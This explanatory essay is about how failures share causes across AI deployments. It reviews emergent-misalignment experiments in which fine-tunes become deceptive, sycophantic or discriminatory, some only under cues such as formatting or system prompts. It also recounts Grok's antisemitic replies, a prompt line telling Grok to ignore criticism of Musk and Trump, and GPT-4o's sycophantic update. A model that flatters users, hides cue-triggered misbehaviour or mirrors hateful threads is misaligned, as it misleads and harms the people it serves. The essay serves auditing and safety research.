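Reliability engineers distinguish failures that share a cause from failures that look alike. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines the first under *common cause failures* (2015) and the second under *common mode failures* (2024). In common mode failures, different items fail in the same way, though a note in the entry says the causes can differ.

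The advisers' failures share a cause but take two forms, bad advice to buy and bad advice to sell. Failures with different causes can also look the same. The bank's agent and the tutor might both state the wrong interest on a loan, the agent because it retrieved an old price list and the tutor because it made an arithmetic mistake. Correcting the price list would fix only the agent's error.

Some of the software programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined shared a root fault but failed different tests. Conversely, in Knight and Leveson's experiment, many of the cases in which programs failed on the same input came from faults that looked unrelated.

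### What a single misalignment rate leaves out

Two fine-tunes with the same misalignment rate might be harmful in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests this with EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately: abusive content, hostility toward humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and sycophancy.

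The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 adapters. The datasets included insecure code, wrong mathematics, and bad advice about cars, careers, law and medicine. EMERGE has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each behavior. Before testing an adapter, the researchers removed items on the same subject as its training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

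If a model showed behavior *b* at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterward, its score is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behavior rose to the highest possible rate. Dividing by 1 − *r* makes a rise count for more when the model had little room to get worse. For example, Gemma-4-31B already scored as deceptive on 70 percent of the relevant answers, so an average rise of 12 percentage points gave it a deception score of 0.425. The table shows each model's average over the 13 datasets, first for all eight behaviors together and then for three of them.

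| Starting model | All behaviors | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
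| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The same 13 datasets did far more harm to some starting models than to others. As a control, the researchers trained the models on harmless data, which almost always consisted of good answers to the same prompts. Adapters trained on the harmless data averaged −0.023, compared with 0.233 for those trained on the harmful data, so the content of the answers caused most of the change.

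Ministral, at one end of the ranking, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its score may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B, at the other end, may have scored near zero because this kind of adapter has little effect on its architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers have full attention. The other 48 pass information between tokens through a different component, which the adapters left unchanged. Another way of fine-tuning the model could do more damage.

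The researchers then gave all 104 adapters the eight open-ended questions standard in studies of emergent misalignment. The misalignment rate on these questions was a fairly good guide to the total amount of change. When two adapters had identical rates, their average scores typically differed by only 0.041. But the rate was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception.

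Many of those pairs probably match because both rates are zero. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced 0.00 on those questions, but a deception score of 0.31. A tutoring company that had trained a model on wrong mathematics and checked it only with the standard questions would have found nothing wrong.

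The 68 percent figure doesn't apply directly to the bank and the tutor, because the pairs include adapters of different starting models. Retesting the same adapter on different samples of questions typically gave a largest gap of 0.07, well below the 0.28 for pairs with identical rates. But the researchers trained each adapter only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would change by chance if they retrained it.

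After subtracting each dataset's average scores, the researchers found that one component explained 77.5 percent of the remaining variation, with all eight behaviors rising and falling together. This pattern could come from a single underlying mechanism, but it could also arise because fine-tuning had damaged several safeguards at once. The subtraction also left only differences between starting models trained on the same data. It removed the kind of difference that exists between the bank and the tutor, which have the same starting model but different data.

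### Does a fix for one fine-tune work on another?

A stronger test is to find what drives misalignment in one fine-tune, remove it from another, and see whether the second improves. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 with several adapters of one model, each trained on narrow harmful data. According to Nadaf's summary, they computed a direction for each misaligned fine-tune by taking the average difference in internal activity between it and the starting model. The directions from different datasets had a similarity above 0.8 in all but four of the model's layers.

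Soligo and colleagues removed one fine-tune's misalignment direction from its own activity at every layer, which reduced its misalignment rate from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes trained on other data with different adapter settings eliminated 90 percent of the misalignment in one and 78 percent in the other. If each fine-tune had become harmful through its own mechanism, removing a direction taken from one should have had little effect on the others. Nadaf also found a shared direction in three published adapters, which fits this result.

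The same fix can increase misalignment when the training data has a different format. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, the model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30 percent. A provider that applied a fix from one customer's fine-tune to everyone's could make some of them worse.

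*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looks for shared parts instead of a shared direction. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time, a component that carries information from one token to another, from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activity toward misalignment.

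Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five in all three fine-tunes. If each top five were picked at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. That comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because all the top heads were in the six layers just before the one where Haseeb and Tahir took their measurements, and heads that close to it might rank highly after any fine-tuning.

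Their next experiment is more convincing. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misalignment rate | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
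| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the replacement had not simply broken the models. Haseeb and Tahir then swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. On average, heads from another fine-tune restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads of the financial and sports fine-tunes were largely interchangeable.

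The experiment used only nine test questions and one model of 3 billion parameters. All three datasets also consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found similar directions. Swapping heads between a fine-tune trained on advice and one trained on code would be more informative.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found a similar convergence in the weights. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed them in similar directions, and models made by blending two of the fine-tunes remained harmful. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, concludes that evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment is limited. That is a fair description of the evidence for fine-tunes trained on data in different formats, but it seems too pessimistic about models trained on harmful advice, since removing or swapping the suspected parts changed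 their behavior in the expected way.

### Failures that appear only with a cue

Deployments with identical weights can share a fault and still look different if the fault appears only in a particular context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

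Formatting can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt told the models to write their answers as Python strings, as in the coding examples, training data with only 20 percent insecure code produced rates of 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

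These results qualify two reassuring findings about emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on data where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with GPT-4.1 on plain questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question said that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Retraining on good data also did not fully remove the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples passed the standard test, but 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned when it was asked for Python strings.

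An operator could supply a cue by accident. Inoculation prompting, a proposed protection, adds a system prompt to the training examples to give a reason for the bad behavior in them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model behaved better without a system prompt. But innocent system prompts, such as one telling it to be maximally truth-seeking, brought out misaligned answers that the original GPT-4.1 did not give. If the bank and the tutor both ran this model, and only the bank told it to be truth-seeking, the bank would probably blame its own prompt for the misaligned answers.

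Dubiński and colleagues point out that misaligned examples in real training are usually mixed with far more good ones, as in their experiments. If this happened in a provider's own training, every deployment would have the fault, but it might show in very few. Suppose a thousand deployments share such a model and 20 of them use the format that triggers the fault. An auditor who tested 50 deployments at random would have about a 35 percent chance of picking none of the 20. An auditor who picked exactly one would see a single bad product among 50 and might well treat it as that operator's problem. Any of the other 980 deployments could also start failing if its operator adopted the format.

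Good training data can also produce failures confined to one subject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on aligned examples from one subject made them more misaligned on that subject. A small Llama model gave misaligned answers on 31.2 percent of a privacy test after training on aligned privacy examples, compared with 13 percent after training on safety examples. The bank's fine-tune could get worse on one subject and the tutor's on another in the same way, and an auditor comparing the two products' bad answers would see no resemblance.

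### How could an auditor find the shared cause?

An auditor without access to the weights could test the investment advisers by asking each one the same question twice, once with a profile that leans toward buying and once with a profile that leans toward selling. The evidence about the stock is the same both times, so the advice should be too. If nearly all the advisers reverse their advice, they share a tendency to agree with the profile they are given, even though their original answers looked evenly balanced.

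Changing one layer at a time can then show where the tendency comes from. If the reversals continue without the bank's instructions but stop when a different model is used, the shared weights are the likely source. If they occur only with the instructions, the bank may have told its adviser to go along with customers, and the tutor probably doesn't have the same problem.

To trace conditional failures, which appear only in some contexts, an auditor could put the same harmful and harmless questions to the bank's model and the tutor's model, using each deployment's real system prompt and formatting. The auditor would then swap the two contexts and repeat the questions. If both models fail in the same context, the cause is probably something they share, whereas a failure that occurs only in the bank's model suggests a problem with its fine-tuning.

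All of these tests need more than one answer to each question. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. In each of four misaligned models, the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the added tokens. Two products could therefore give very different answers to nearly the same question without having different faults. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing many wordings and comparing the averages.

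Access to the weights allows a more direct test. A researcher could use the bank's failures alone to find the part of the network that seems to cause them, then disable that part in the tutor's model. If the bank's and the tutor's failures share a mechanism, the tutor should fail much less often than it does when the researcher disables a random part of the same size, and it should still be able to explain fractions. Putting the bank's version of that part into the tutor's model should bring the failures back. Anyone can run this test on an open model, but only the provider, or someone it gives access to the weights, can run it on a closed one.

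A proposed mechanism should also predict failures that nobody has seen yet. If the investment advisers fail because they agree with their customers, the auditor can survey customers' leanings before the next big news story and predict the net orders. A correct forecast of 400 extra purchases would be much better evidence for this mechanism than a comparison of the old answers.

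## What happened when one change to Grok's instructions reached its users?

In July 2025, a real chatbot had a fault similar to that of the invented adviser that endorses whatever each customer already thinks. Grok is the name of a family of language models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and of several products that use them. One is a bot on the social network X that publishes a reply when anyone tags @grok in a post. On July 8 it published a series of antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI blamed a code change that had added old instructions to the model's input.

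Everyone who tagged the bot got answers from the same weights under the same instructions from xAI. Only the thread of posts and replies it was answering differed.

### Two changes in two days

xAI made two changes that week that are easy to confuse because their wording is similar. The first was to the bot's system prompt, which xAI publishes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI added lines to it on the evening of Sunday, July 6, according to The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One line told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

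Outsiders know about the second change only from a statement by xAI, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated software that prepares the bot's input. The update unexpectedly added instructions that xAI had stopped using.

| Pacific time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" | Public post |
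| July 6, about 4 PM | xAI adds the lines on media bias and political incorrectness | Published prompt |
| July 7, about 11 PM | The code change adds the deprecated instructions | xAI's statement |
| July 8, morning | xAI's staff notice bad replies and start to investigate | xAI's statement |
| July 8, during the day | The bot praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" | Public posts |
| July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X | xAI's statement |
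| July 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 | Public announcement |
| July 11, late evening | xAI apologizes and explains | Public post |

The deprecated instructions were active for about 16 hours. If xAI's staff noticed the bad replies before noon, they left the bot running for at least another three hours. NPR reported that the bot seemed to stop writing text on Tuesday afternoon, answered with images for a while, and then stopped posting images too, which roughly matches xAI's account. The Grok team apologized late on Friday night, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

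The timing gives xAI's explanation some support. The published lines had been in place for about 31 hours when the code change went live. In that time, users noticed a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The replies praising Hitler came on July 8, after the code change.

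But one antisemitic reply came before either change. On July 5, Grok wrote that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios and that critics blame this for "subversive" themes in films, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). In June, it had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to the technology site eWeek. The improvement Musk announced on July 4 may explain the difference. The question may also explain it, since the user in July had asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood.

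### How one instruction produced many different replies

xAI listed the deprecated instructions and singled out three of them. The first told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its response. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI says it identified these lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which ones matter.

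None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. That content came from the threads and from the model's training. In the investment adviser formula, *A*ᵢ = *mL*ᵢ, *m* was 1 while the deprecated instructions were active, and *L*ᵢ was the leaning of thread *i*. Each reply would therefore match the tone of its thread, whether that was a friendly conversation about baseball or one full of hatred.

The best-known thread began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok remarked on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

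In other threads, neo-Nazi accounts got the bot to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got violent sexual stories from it. The deprecated instructions also told it to reply in the language of the post, so the offense differed from country to country. Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission over comments about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after insults to President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The insults to Polish politicians and the praise of Hitler had little wording in common, although by xAI's account both came from the same few lines of instructions.

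The threads could also get worse as they went on. The bot's replies became part of the text it had to match, and xAI says the instructions reinforced any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. Because the replies were public, people who saw one could try to provoke a worse one. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage". Some of the failures therefore clustered because users copied each other, which would rarely happen among the customers of a bank's private support agent.

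### An instruction that ignored the question

A fault two months earlier had the opposite pattern. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the bot's prompt without authorization, according to an xAI statement quoted by the technology writer John Gruber (2025). The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot then brought up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to dozens of posts, according to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database. One user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate got an answer that didn't mention baseball.

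In May the reply hardly depended on the thread, so *A*ᵢ was close to *m* alone, and anyone who read ten replies could see that they shared a cause. In July the instructions made the reply depend heavily on the thread, so the shared cause was harder to recognize from the text.

Outsiders could also partly check xAI's May explanation. According to Informed Comment (2025), independent researchers got similar replies when they put an instruction to treat the claims as true before their own questions. This makes the explanation plausible, although the researchers had to guess the instruction's original wording.

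In an even earlier and much less conspicuous change, in February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the line because they could read the system prompt, and xAI then removed it. An answer that leaves out two names looks normal, so thousands of people could get the same distorted answer without anyone suspecting a fault.

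After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. A review of prompt edits could easily miss the July fault, which xAI traced to code that altered the prompt indirectly. xAI also says that it tests each new model and the bot's specialized prompt before release, but it did not say in its statement whether it ran those tests on the July 7 update.

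### Which Grok products failed?

xAI says that the fault affected only the bot on X, and no other service that relies on a Grok model. It calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model". An essay from the time by Zvi Mowshowitz, *No Grok No*, agrees as far as outsiders could tell. All the reports Mowshowitz had seen indicated that Grok behaved normally in its private chat tab, and that only the public bot had gone wrong.

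The reports about private chats are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bad answer in a private chat would become known only if the user shared it, while anyone could search the bot's public replies. Still, a company that offered a private product with the same fault would probably have heard from some of its users over 16 hours. The explanation also gives a good reason for the difference, which is that the update changed the input of one product. If the bank's agent and the tutor had run on the same Grok model through xAI's API, they would not have received the deprecated instructions.

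The weights may still have played a part. xAI said the model had not changed, but it could already have had a tendency that the new instructions brought out. Musk seemed to blame the model too. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours on the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Mowshowitz was confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned Grok. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, which offer another explanation.

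If the weights did contribute, other products on the same model had the same tendency but lacked the instruction that triggered it. A bank could add such an instruction without realizing the risk, because telling a support agent to match the customer's tone seems harmless. The July episode doesn't show how such an agent would have behaved, because nobody reported how operators' products responded to similar threads.

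Several parts of xAI's account are hard to verify. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, so the line could have been in use without being published. An X user quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that a larger prompt change two days earlier had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Removing those warnings would have made the bot easier to mislead, and xAI didn't mention the removal in its explanation.

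Outsiders also can't simply repeat the experiment with the instructions that xAI listed, because they would be testing a different model. The bot was running on Grok 3 at the time, but since May 15, 2026, xAI's API has answered requests for Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, according to a copy of xAI's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

### Forty-one political questions

The New York Times ran a more controlled test of the effects of Grok's published prompts, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, through the API under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This recreated older versions of the public chatbot without the influence of threads on X.

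When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May 16 prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. When asked how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite" on July 8 and two on July 11. By then the prompt also included an instruction not to trust mainstream media blindly.

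By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on the government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder describes the same answers as still leaning left. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left and at most about six did not move.

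So xAI could change most of the political answers that X users received by editing a few sentences, without any training. It could less easily control the direction of the change. If one user asked about taxes and another asked about abortion on the same day, the same edit could have moved their answers in opposite directions. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it still criticized Musk every day.

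Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the Times examined thousands of answers, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the overall shift. A change of model is harder to rule out, because Grok 4 came out on July 9. The comparison isolates the effect of the prompt only if the reporters ran every prompt on the same weights.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Operators who used that version would have avoided most of the slant, as well as the deprecated instructions. But the test can't confirm xAI's explanation of July 8, because the Times recreated the published prompts, which never included the line Willison looked for.

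### How much can one incident establish?

The May and July episodes are good evidence that a fault in a provider's instructions can make a product fail for many unrelated people at once. The people who asked about baseball and cartoons in May had nothing in common except the bot, and the replies began on the day of the prompt change. The cause of the July failure is less certain because xAI took several steps within days. It deleted the deprecated instructions, removed the published line about politically incorrect claims, announced that it would block hate speech before the bot posted it, and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Any of these could have stopped the antisemitic replies, so the bot's recovery doesn't identify the cause.

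xAI's internal experiments would be better evidence. It compared versions of the instructions with and without particular lines, and it reran the threads that had gone wrong to confirm the repair. However, it gave only the conclusions, without saying how often the bot failed in each version.

xAI also did not say how many replies the bot wrote in the 16 hours or what share of them were antisemitic. The famous examples are not a random sample. Mowshowitz points out that people chose them for being outrageous, that many users were trying to provoke the bot, and that posts can contain invisible instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X* lists 34 news reports, but many of them describe the same few replies.

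Without a failure rate, nobody can calculate the correlation ρ, and it could be surprisingly small. Suppose that the bot writes 100,000 replies in each of 100 periods. In one period a faulty instruction makes 1 percent of them hateful, and in the other 99 there are no hateful replies. The average failure rate *p* is then 0.0001, and

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.00000099}{0.00009999} \approx 0.01$$

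All 1,000 hateful replies have the same cause, but the correlation between any two replies is only about 0.01. The correlation would be 1 if the instruction had spoiled every reply in that period, as the one in May seemed to do for a while. So a low correlation between individual replies doesn't rule out a common cause.

### How the old posts reached a new model

Grok 4 soon had a fault separate from the July 7 code change. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, a new instruction not to rely on outside sources for questions about Grok's identity.

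The new model had different weights, and xAI had already deleted the instructions it blamed for the original posts. But people had copied those posts across the web, and web search put them back into the model's input. One product's failure can cause another to fail even if they share neither weights nor a prompt, as long as both can read the same pages. The bank's agent and the tutor would be vulnerable in the same way if they searched the web for information about themselves.

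Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompt to stop this and said "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A change to the model could also help operators who write their own prompts.

Other changes to Grok's answers are harder to trace to a layer. Here & Now describes a user who asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered that it was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates. Editing the prompt would be the quickest way to make that change, but the new answer doesn't show which method xAI used.

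In January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation feature on X to paying subscribers after users had generated undressed images of women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on January 9 that the standalone Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription. The faulty instructions of the previous July had likewise not automatically extended from one product to the others.

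## What happens to deployments when the provider updates the model?

xAI's faulty instructions changed the input of one product. When a provider changes the model itself, the change can reach the bank's agent and the tutor as well, though not necessarily on the same day. The timing depends mostly on how each company gets the model. An operator can request a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version, or an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

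| How a deployment gets the model | What happens after the provider releases an update |
|---|---|
| The provider's own app | Most users move to the new version within days |
| An alias | The product moves when the provider repoints the alias |
| A snapshot | Nothing changes until the operator switches or the provider retires the snapshot |
| A fine-tune on the provider's servers | It keeps its old starting weights and retires with them |
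| Downloaded weights | Nothing changes until the operator replaces them |

OpenAI changed which model the alias "chat-latest" points to in June, August, October and November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI lets developers test with this alias but recommends other models for live products. ChatGPT users have less control. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from the app in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

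*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot it uses, so an auditor who finds a fault in a chatbot can't tell whether the bank's product runs on the same version. One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence for the scores.

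Two operators who choose the same version can still lose it at different times if they buy it from different companies. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. GPT-4o is also being withdrawn in stages. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" on February 17, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Two dated snapshots from 2024 will remain in the API until January 14, 2027.

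Snapshots limit how many products a faulty update reaches at once. Suppose a thousand products each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and a faulty update raises it to 30 percent. If they all follow an alias, about 300 fail that day. If 600 of them use an older snapshot, about 126 fail, and the provider may repair the fault before those 600 move to the new version.

But a snapshot keeps only part of a deployment constant. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can also change safety policies and the software that serves a model without changing the address that products connect to. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them. If the bank's agent had read photographs of checks, the bug could have made it misread them, but it would not have affected a text-only tutor on the same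 model.

### Retirement can make products more alike

An operator can't stay on a hosted snapshot forever. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down its remaining API snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all of them. If the bank uses GPT-4o and the tutoring company uses GPT-4.1 mini, and both follow that advice, their products, which now run on different weights, will run on the same ones. They will probably also switch at about the same time, because they share a deadline.

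OpenAI announced these shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Its *Deprecations* page doesn't explain the shorter notice.

Customers' fine-tunes of these models will shut down on the same day, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. A bank with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has to start training any replacement on OpenAI's service before that cutoff. It can't simply move its adapter to another model, because the correction *BA* was trained to fit one particular *W*₀. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

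Many fine-tuned models could disappear on the same day. One customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that only GPT-4.1 variants were still available for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Operators who then rely on prompts alone will lose the weight differences their training created, including any that weakened the model's refusals.

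### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using the app each week. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). So one change could have harmed different people in different ways, as with the investment adviser that endorses whatever each customer already believes.

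OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer. In simplified form, the total reward is

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where *r*ᵢ is the score from one signal and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

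A modest change in the weights given to two training signals can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on users' ratings, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.53. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.54. Training would then push every user's model toward flattery, even though neither signal's scores had changed.

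The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. That fits the experiments with students' profiles, in which the effect of memory varied greatly between models.

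OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Results from the other automated tests generally looked good, as did those from the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this test may have had the same bias toward pleasing answers as the new reward signal, which would have made it less reliable at catching the problem.

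Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also thought the biggest mistake was using the results of the automated tests and the A/B test to overrule the testers.

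The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI updates the model centrally, the fault reached everyone within two days, but OpenAI could also remove it quickly.

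OpenAI's update is strong evidence that a provider's training can be a shared cause of failure across deployments. Sycophancy worsened after the update, and OpenAI identified the new model as the source and withdrew it. The evidence on which part of the training was responsible is weaker, because OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also didn't publish the share of answers that were sycophantic before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how strongly users' failures were correlated.

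### Did the update reach operators?

Operators who used dated snapshots almost certainly did not receive the faulty model. On the day the release finished, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available in ChatGPT but not yet in the API. OpenAI's release notes are consistent with this. The entry for an earlier update, on March 27, lists the new version as available in both ChatGPT and the API, while the April 25 entry doesn't mention the API.

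Deployments that used the plain name "gpt-4o" were probably safe too. After the March update, a post in another developer forum thread, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, said the name still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. A model fine-tuned from that snapshot would also still have been based on the older weights.

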